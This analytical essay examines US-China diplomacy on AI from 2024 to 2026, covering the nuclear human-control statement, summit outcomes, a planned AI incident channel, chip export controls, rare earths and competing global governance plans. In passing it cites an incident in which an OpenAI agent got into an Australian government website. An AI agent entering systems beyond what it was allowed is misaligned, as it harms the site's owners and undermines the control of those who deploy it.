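The statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have started around the time of the California summit or earlier. Sullivan admits that it looks easy to make, since hardly any reasonable person wants to hand nuclear weapons over to a machine. He attributes the delay partly to Chinese officials being "inherently sceptical of US risk-reduction proposals" and partly to Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. By accepting that language in talks with Washington, China would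 be publicly separating itself from Moscow on a question of nuclear security.

If Sullivan is right, Chinese leaders may have agreed with the sentence from the start but seen a disadvantage in stating it jointly with the United States. His explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the negotiations. He had a reason to stress how hard the work was, and the Chinese negotiators might explain the delay differently.

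Geopolitechs takes the statement to mean that AI must not decide on nuclear strikes alone. But the commitment covers only the final decision. An AI system could still wrongly warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response within minutes, and a human would still formally make the decision. Neither government agreed to show the other how its nuclear command works, so neither can check that the other is complying. The two countries also gave up little if neither was planning to automate the decision. Sullivan values the commitment mainly as proof that they can manage a danger together while competing for the lead in AI.

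Little followed from it. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and according to Geopolitechs his administration was lukewarm about restarting talks on AI safety. Negotiations on AI were mostly about chips. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while AI was developing so fast and incidents were becoming more common.

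### Beijing, May 2026

By the spring of 2026, the American government had a new reason to talk with China about AI. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. The article predicts that Chinese models will soon have comparable abilities, and argues that new talks could succeed even though earlier ones failed.

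Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and signed nothing on AI. On the flight home, reporters asked Trump what kind of guardrails, or safety limits, he and Xi had discussed. He answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments had never publicly agreed on what such guardrails would cover.

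In a Fox News interview, which Geopolitechs reproduces, he said that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a country he was competing with. He also said several times that the United States was leading China by a lot.

Bessent described a much more definite result. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting advanced AI models. He also named the coming talks on AI as one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an analysis by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

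The official American summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. China confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said so in answer to a reporter's question at a press briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

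Beijing put the agreement on record and Washington did not, which is odd if the Chinese are as suspicious of American proposals as Sullivan thinks. One possible reason is that the Chinese government wanted the dialogue for its own sake. In June, the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, Tian reports in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*. Another possible reason is that the White House wrote its summary for American farmers and manufacturers, who have little to gain from talks about AI.

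Asia Times (2026) describes other, less friendly Chinese commentators and state media who believed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. They expected the Americans to tighten their controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks. They had some grounds for suspicion, since protecting intellectual property was expected to be near the top of the agenda, along with the risks of frontier AI.

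### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first round of talks under Trump took place on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). They had much else to discuss, including a trade-war truce that was about to run out and the Americans' wish for more rare-earth magnets from China.

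Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI, but it was the first only under the two countries' trade negotiations. Diplomats and security officials had led earlier talks in Geneva in 2024, whereas the three officials named in accounts of the New York talks all deal with trade or the economy. Including AI in the trade negotiations gives it a place in a forum that had already met seven times and has the attention of both presidents. But it also ties AI to tariffs and minerals, so a dispute over magnets could delay talks about runaway AI.

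In New York, the Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). One of Xi's main aims for the week was to get the chip controls loosened.

Trump sounded far less interested than his Treasury secretary. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had to keep AI "always under human control".

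*'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account that China's foreign ministry published after the private meeting. According to this account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and Trump replied that they should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation because AI concerns the future of humanity. Trump's reply seems inconsistent with his post the same morning. By the next day, the White House had not published its own account, so the only official record of Trump's words was Chinese.

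The two governments then each published a list of results. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in full, compare as follows:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Late on Friday 25 September | Saturday 26 September |
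| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to set one up for "SI incidents" | Agreed to set one up for "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that officials must have negotiated a common text. The largest difference is the name for AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, not for superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The name itself is unimportant, but the episode is a reason to be cautious when only one side announces that both have agreed.

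The dates differ only slightly. Under the Chinese wording, the next exchange had to take place in November, while the American wording could also cover an earlier meeting.

A more serious weakness is that neither text defines an incident. The American proposal concerned threats to national security, but the published wording omits that condition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

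Two incidents at OpenAI that summer show why the definition matters. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company. In the other, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. A narrow definition would leave both out, because China suffered no known harm from either. Under a broad definition, Washington would have had to report them, and a Chinese laboratory could have learned from them how such failures begin.

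The two governments can use the channel to share only what they find out, so its usefulness depends on the reporting rules each has at home. News of an AI accident would usually start inside a company, which would first have to notice the problem and tell its own government. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but a president who sees missiles on radar already knows what to ask about.

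Officials soon gave differing interpretations of what had been agreed. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Xinhua), which goes further than exchanging views about it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since two countries can act together without a world body, but Wang was promising joint action while Kratsios was stressing how little the Americans had promised.

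At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating better during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The Chinese statement gave few details. The published summary does not connect the memorandum with AI, but such an arrangement could help if an AI-controlled drone or ship did something its commanders had not intended.

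### Three accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the presidents' third meeting of the year, Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release. This was an American hope and not yet an agreement, but it was more specific than anything in the September texts. He wanted the two nations to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", words Sullivan could have used to describe managed competition.

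Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Trump said that both leaders saw a need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that he told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of them. On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two positions are compatible only if the guardrails are very light or apply to something other than American companies.

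According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same words in Washington, and Chinese officials have used similar ones in many other places. The phrase could refer to weapons, chatbots or a future AI that improves itself, and both governments could agree to it without changing anything at home.

Bessent gave the most specific account. Back in the United States on 20 November, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But Voice of America noted in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..."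 (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side had explained how it would work.

If both governments meant it, Bessent's version would go much further than the 2024 sentence, because it covers every military decision made with AI, not only the use of nuclear weapons. Applied strictly, it could bar a ship's defences from firing at an incoming missile without an order. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who spends five seconds approving each target on a computer-generated list is involved, but may not know whether the computer is right.

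There are reasons to doubt that the two governments settled anything so broad. Only Treasury Secretary Bessent is on record announcing it, his department has no command over the military, and the Chinese government did not publish it. The White House also claimed in September that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence", which his government has not used. But Bessent has been right before. In May, he spoke about AI talks that the White House left out of its summary, and those talks took place four months later. His latest claim could still appear in a signed text, though his protocol on non-state actors has not yet done so.

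### Did the November round meet, and does the channel work?

Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the dialogue was scheduled but had not begun. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round had taken place. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and Washington might count that as the promised exchange. But a few minutes between two presidents who also had to discuss trade, oil and rare earths would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who know how to test an AI model. Unless one of the governments confirms that officials met, the second round seems to have been either delayed or held in secret.

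The two governments have agreed to the channel, but there is no public sign yet that it exists or works. Neither has named an office to run it, reported a test of the line or mentioned any messages. Some secrecy would be normal, because countries rarely publish their warnings to each other. But the governments also haven't named a contact point or defined an incident, which they could do without revealing anything sensitive.

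### Why the agreements are few and general

The two countries reached all these agreements while competing hard. The United States tightened its limits on AI chips again three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and they still discussed AI there. Intense rivalry therefore does not make agreement impossible, though it may well affect what kind of agreement is possible. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which requires relatively little trust, and have made a few broad statements about human control that neither can check. They have not agreed to test AI models to a common standard or to limit anything that either of them wants to build.

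Rivalry alone cannot explain the timing, however. It was intense throughout, yet the two governments held talks in 2024, held none in 2025, and agreed on a good deal more in 2026. The leaders must be part of the explanation, since Biden wanted a dialogue on AI and Trump's administration did not pursue one in its first year. Then, within a few months, AI became much better at finding security flaws and a truce in the trade war calmed the relationship.

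The record does not show how much each of these two causes contributed. Bessent's worries about banks and non-state actors suggest that the new dangers mattered. The dialogue took place within the trade talks, which suggests that the truce mattered too.

Trump's dislike of regulation is a good explanation for the vague results of 2026. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, and he could hardly offer Xi binding rules on AI development that he refuses to impose on American companies. But it doesn't explain why Biden's administration, which favoured safety rules, came away with only a single sentence after more than a year. Trump's attitude is also partly connected to the rivalry, since he told Fox News that competition made guardrails hard to propose.

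Sullivan's point about Chinese suspicion is a better explanation for the Biden period. Both sides were also openly suspicious in September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter rules on frontier AI. Trump dismissed the fears behind those calls as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state media called them fearmongering meant to help the United States. The two accusations cannot both be true, and they show how easily each country can see a safety proposal as a trick by the other.

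Despite Chinese suspicion, Beijing confirmed the dialogue in May, when the White House would not, and urged more cooperation in September. China gives up little by talking. The talks confirm its standing as one of the two leading AI powers and give it another chance to complain about chip controls. The American proposals so far have also been modest. A harder test of China's willingness to cooperate would be an accident in a Chinese laboratory that Beijing could keep quiet about, or an American request to see how China tests its AI models.

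Russia's position helps explain the delay over the 2024 nuclear statement, but there is no sign that Russia slowed the dialogue or the incident channel. Its views would matter again if the United States and China tried to extend the statement, for example to AI in systems that warn of a nuclear attack, because Russia would then come under pressure to accept the same limits.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), published three months before the New York talks, offers a less political explanation. It accepts that mistrust and a lack of political will are obstacles, but adds that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test AI models with authority over national security. The record supports this. Leadership of the American side passed from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury, and leadership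 of the Chinese side passed from the Foreign Ministry to a vice-premier in charge of trade talks. The American government's testers, at CAISI, work for none of these bodies. It would not be obvious which officials in the two governments should contact each other after an AI accident.

Rivals can fix a problem of this kind without much trust if their leaders want to. The trade talks suggest that they can move faster when that will exists. The Beijing summit that led to the AI dialogue also created a Board of Trade. By September the board had a figure to work with, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and by mid-November its officials had met to decide which goods would qualify. They had not reached a final agreement, but they knew what they were negotiating about, whereas the two governments had not yet defined an AI incident. The comparison is a little unfair because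 goods are easier to count than dangers, but defining an incident requires no new technology or access to a rival's laboratories.

Sullivan would ask for more patience, since the rules and inspections of nuclear arms control, he recalls, took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain. The talks under Trump were only two months old when the presidents met in Shenzhen, which may partly explain why they had so little substance. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the whole period since 2023, because the two governments went more than two years of it without meeting. Chinese caution and Russia's objections probably explain most of the slow progress in 2024, and Trump's reluctance probably explains most of the vagueness in 2026. In both periods, the reluctant side could cite rivalry as a respectable reason to hold back.

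## Do chip controls and other disputes get in the way of safety talks?

Chinese officials regularly complain about American export controls when the two governments discuss AI. They protested the controls in Geneva in 2024, and Xi wanted them loosened when he visited Washington in 2026. But China has not publicly broken off talks on AI because of them. It has suspended other talks over Taiwan, and it has mostly answered economic pressure with its own. The controls probably do less damage to the talks than to deeper cooperation, such as inspections.

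### How the controls work and how they grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, which companies need a licence to send to certain countries or customers. BIS can judge applications case by case or start from a "presumption of denial", which usually means refusal. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the controls also cover foreign products that depend on American technology.

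The first Trump administration got the Netherlands to withhold from China the machines that make the most advanced chips. The Biden administration then restricted exports of the chips themselves.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, and licences for companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate |
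| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and the parameters of some AI models, which the Trump administration never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on chips such as Nvidia's H200, in place of presumed denial |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres abroad that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies |

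The latest rule covers rented chips. BIS (2026) had confirmed in May that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still needed licences, but a Chinese developer could use chips in Malaysia that somebody else owned. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

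An H100 counts for nearly 16,000 of these units, so the limit is about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt.

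### "Small yard, high fence"

Sullivan called his approach to these controls "small yard, high fence". The yard is a short list of technologies with serious military or intelligence uses, and the fence is a strict ban on selling them to China. Everything else, including ordinary chips for games and electronics, stays open to trade. He put AI chips in the yard because, even before ChatGPT came out, his team believed that AI would transform almost everything and that compute would determine who led.

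Keeping the controls narrow also had a diplomatic purpose. Sullivan told The Wire China that this restraint showed Beijing that the United States could go further but was choosing not to, so China should be careful about how hard it retaliated.

Beijing calls the controls containment. After the November 2026 rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Nathan Labenz made a similar case to Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution, recalling that Japan, cut off from oil before the Second World War, decided it had only a short time to act and attacked Pearl Harbor.

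Labenz also thought the aims of the controls had expanded. As he understood it, supporters first wanted to deny China a few advanced military uses, then frontier AI, and finally the ability to run as many AI workers as the United States. He asked whether Chinese people might conclude that America wanted to deny them an AI doctor.

Sullivan said it did not. He found the comparison with Japan weak, because the controls cover only the best chips and he had seen no sign that China felt it had to go to war over them. But he accepted that large language models had changed his team's thinking about which technologies to restrict. He also said there was no practical way to sell China chips for hospitals and keep them out of weapons, since Chinese technology companies have close ties to the country's armed forces.

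That answer partly supports Beijing's complaint. If nobody can separate military from civilian uses, a control on military AI will also hold back civilian AI. Morrison Foerster says the controls are meant to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for both. In September 2022, a month before the first big chip rule, Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies. Even if his aims were narrower than Beijing believes, Chinese leaders have to plan for the controls' effect on their economy.

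### Poisoned trust or leverage?

Critics of the chip controls argue that they damage trust. A government that thinks its rival is holding it back has little reason to help that rival feel safe, and refusing to talk is an easy way to retaliate. If the critics are right, we would expect China to cancel or delay talks after new controls, cite the controls as the reason, and become more willing to cooperate when Washington loosens them.

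In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan instead writes that greater technological strength will give the United States more leverage to secure agreements on risk, but he doesn't explain exactly how. Washington could offer chips in return for safety promises, in which case there should be a record of such offers. Or China might negotiate because it is behind and wants limits on a stronger rival, in which case it should offer more when the American lead is large.

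The second version fits Sullivan's policy better. He and Campbell advised against offering concessions in exchange for cooperation, and he told The Wire China that even the H200, a chip Trump agreed to let China buy, should have stayed under export controls. But if Washington never intends to lift a control, China cannot get it lifted by behaving well.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by the student Charlie Andrade, uses the political scientist William Norris's conditions for economic leverage to explain why tariffs and export controls failed to change China's course. In Norris's account, economic pressure works when the country applying it needs the trade less than its target does, the target can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere, and the demand is small enough to accept.

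Chips meet the first condition fairly well and the second only partly, because of smuggling and Huawei. The third creates a problem for Sullivan. China has agreed to a hotline for AI accidents, a small request, without getting any chips in return. Washington would need leverage to get a limit on frontier AI, but Chinese leaders might refuse one whatever the US offered.

### China has suspended talks over Taiwan

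In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by suspending talks on climate change and cancelling several military ones. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Neither climate change nor nuclear arms control had anything to do with the dispute, but China was willing to give up talks that served its own interests to show how much Taiwan mattered.

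China has not reacted to chip controls in this way. The first big package of controls came in October 2022, and a month later Xi and Biden agreed in Bali to reopen the climate talks. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, and Xi agreed to talks on AI that November, two days before the new rule took effect. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 took place with both sets of controls in force. In December 2024, less than two weeks after another round of controls, the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation, which Sullivan cites as evidence that competition leaves room for joint work.

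This is good evidence against the strongest form of the poisoned-trust argument. It is much weaker evidence that the controls do no harm, because they have been in force throughout official talks on AI, so there are no talks without controls to compare. The controls may well have added to the Chinese suspicion that Sullivan partly blames for the slow progress on the nuclear sentence.

A future crisis over Taiwan therefore looks like a greater danger to the AI dialogue than another chip rule. But even that is uncertain, because China accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons in November 2024, four months after it suspended the arms control talks.

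The effect of loosening the controls is harder to interpret. From January 2026, Washington allowed case-by-case sales of the H200 chip, and it later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but few arrived. Chinese customs officers were still blocking them in September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two presidents agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, as critics of the controls would predict. But the American trade representative said that chip controls had not come up at that summit, and China was refusing the chips that were supposed to have improved relations. Growing worry about AI and hacking explains the dialogue at least as well.

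### Rare earths

China can also apply pressure, because it dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. After Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, eventually to 145 percent, China began requiring export licences for several of these metals, and some foreign factories ran short of magnets.

Sullivan believes China responded so strongly because the tariffs were so large. China had answered the Biden administration's chip controls by restricting gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, a response he calls "quite manageable". He thinks keeping those controls narrow had signalled restraint, which the tariffs did not. The difference between China's two responses supports him, but by 2025 China had also had more time to prepare its own restrictions.

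Events that autumn fit his explanation less well. In late September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, covering even some foreign products that contain tiny amounts of them. The US extension went far beyond the "small yard" of Sullivan's policy, so it was not really a test of that policy. But it was an export restriction, not a tariff, and it seems to have provoked heavy retaliation. The timing doesn't prove that it did, since China could have been preparing its measures for months.

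At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Controls can clearly be useful in negotiations, but in this case they were traded for relief from other controls, and Washington cannot use the same concession again to get an agreement on testing AI models.

Sullivan blames Trump's officials for repeatedly telling the world how much China could hurt America with rare earths, which led Beijing to conclude that it was in the stronger position. He admits that his own administration moved too slowly to find other suppliers. If Chinese leaders think they are in the stronger position, the American lead in chips will give Washington less leverage over AI than Sullivan expects. American officials still worry about this kind of pressure. In June 2026 Bessent warned that the United States would retaliate against attempts to weaponise supply chains, according to Seth (2026),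 in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

The Trump administration showed little interest in holding AI talks with China in 2025, so the dispute over rare earths had no talks to interrupt.

### New restrictions in the autumn of 2026

Within weeks of agreeing on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, both governments proposed or imposed new restrictions on AI. On 16 October China published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The bans would cover the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would also need permission to install AI models containing restricted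 technology on servers abroad, though foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

China's draft export controls may not be a reply to American controls, though they look like one. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the draft part of the commerce ministry's routine work and says it is not directed at any particular country, but officials would probably say that in either case. The inclusion of solar technology is more persuasive evidence, because China leads the world in that field and has its own reasons to keep the knowledge at home.

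The United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of stealing trade secrets. On 20 October, China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington reverse these measures. In the same statement, it said it hoped the Americans would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry could have threatened to withdraw from the dialogue in retaliation, but it did not.

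BIS released the rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. On 17 November China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still promoted cooperation on AI on 18 November, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

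Xi also went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men talked for an hour on the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

So the rule did not stop the summit. It may have affected the round of AI talks due in November, which neither government appears to have announced. Outsiders cannot tell whether China quietly postponed that round in protest or officials have simply been slow to organise it. The round had not begun before the rule came out either, and neither government has publicly linked the rule to the talks.

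The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests a domestic motive for the rule's timing, since the rule could help the department answer its critics. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips, and observers expected Congress to examine the administration's record on smuggling. The date of the rule therefore doesn't show that Washington was trying to gain leverage before the summit.

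According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so he was both tightening the controls and negotiating on safety. He told CNBC that competition would not affect the two countries' understanding on military AI, AsiaOne reports, which is close to Sullivan's idea of managed competition. There is no public sign that China offered anything on safety to prevent or soften the rule, which it might have done if the controls gave Washington much leverage.

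### Could the controls make AI safer?

Chip controls could reduce some dangers even without an agreement. A developer with fewer chips takes longer to build an AI model that can help with serious cyberattacks, which gives others time to fix their software. The delay would also slow the spread of powerful open-weight AI models.

Chip controls would not affect AI models that people have already downloaded. A company short of chips might also cut safety testing before it cuts training, because testing doesn't attract customers. American controls also don't slow American laboratories, which usually reach dangerous capabilities first.

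China's own draft export controls might help safety talks. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the authorities were concerned about "misuse and abuse", the same words Wang Yi used for the dangers that the two countries should prevent together. But AsiaOne reports that the controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. This would leave open the easiest way for dangerous capabilities to spread.

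Controls can also attach conditions to chip sales. The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious attempt at this, offered the best American chips and AI models to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Trump administration formally scrapped most of it in the November 2026 rule.

The United States attaches conditions to licences for exporting H200 chips to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* says that an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exported chips may have at most half the total computing power of those the seller ships to American customers, and that sellers have to list any intended remote users in China and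 several other countries. These conditions are meant to keep chips away from armed forces and don't require anyone to build safer AI, but they create records of who has large amounts of compute. Governments would need those records if they ever agreed to limit the training of frontier AI.

The controls also give China a strong reason to keep its data centres closed. Smugglers brought in perhaps a third of the country's compute, so a Chinese company that let foreign inspectors count its chips could expose its suppliers and help Washington close their routes. To prevent this, either inspectors would have to be unable to pass on what they saw, or Washington would have to promise not to punish past smuggling. Neither would be easy to arrange. This is probably the controls' most serious harm to safety cooperation, but the talks held so far would not reveal it because negotiators have not asked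 China to show anyone its chips.

Records and conditions work only while Chinese companies want American chips, and critics argue that the controls are ending that demand by pushing China to make its own. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made producing chips domestically a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone considered the controls. The controls did not start the effort, but they could have sped it up, and Andrade thinks they made Chinese officials more determined not to depend on another power.

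Sullivan also sees a contradiction in calling the controls both a threat to China and futile. Labenz thinks both could be true at different times, because the controls may hurt Chinese AI for several years and then lose their effect once China has built a chip industry. On that view, now is the time to use American chips as part of a safety agreement.

Selling more chips might not extend that time by much. China has been turning away H200s it could legally buy. Bessent says it has ordered few because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. Once it catches up, Washington will no longer be able to use its export licences to impose a system for tracking AI chips, and any such system will need the cooperation of Huawei and the Chinese government.

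## Why do Washington and Beijing promote rival plans for governing AI worldwide?

The United States limits what China can buy, and it also competes with China over which technology other countries buy and the rules that come with it. Each government promotes arrangements that suit its own position. The United States has the best chips and AI models, so it benefits when national governments decide who gets them. China has fewer chips, but it has cheap open-weight models and close ties with many developing countries, so it benefits from rules against withholding technology and from forums where those countries hold most of the votes. Rivalry doesn't explain everything, though, because American policy towards the United Nations changed sharply when Trump succeeded Biden.

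### American packages and Chinese downloads

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which included a drive to export the whole American AI "stack" (hardware, AI models, software, applications and standards) to allies and partners. Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, says in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that earlier administrations concentrated on restricting China, while the second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to run on American systems. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan expressed a similar aim at a summit in New Delhi in early 2026: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", as quoted in India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*.

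Under the export programme, companies form consortia that each offer a package covering every layer from hardware to applications. American commercial diplomats show the packages to foreign governments and customers. When a customer picks one, the seller gets faster export reviews and priority for federal financing, as Stan explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

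By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

These numbers show how keen American companies are to sell, but not whether anyone is buying. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned that the programme could approve deals the industry would have pursued anyway. There is more evidence of demand in the Gulf. In late November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal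 with Qatar*, 2026). But Qatar is rich, so the deal is weak evidence that Washington can win over a poorer country that China supplies on credit.

The terms of the American offer can also change with little warning. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restriction after further safeguards were in place. On 16 November, the day it named the export consortia, it released the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Three of them, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, had joined China's new AI organisation four months earlier. There is no sign that the department meant to punish them for joining, but buyers there now have another reason to keep a Chinese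 supplier.

China's offer starts with AI models that anyone can download. Chinese companies also sell networks, cloud services and surveillance systems abroad, often with cheap financing. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, as well as cooperation centres with Southeast Asian countries, the African Union and the BRICS group of emerging economies. A thousand places a year is not many for the whole developing world, and the downloadable models probably matter much more.

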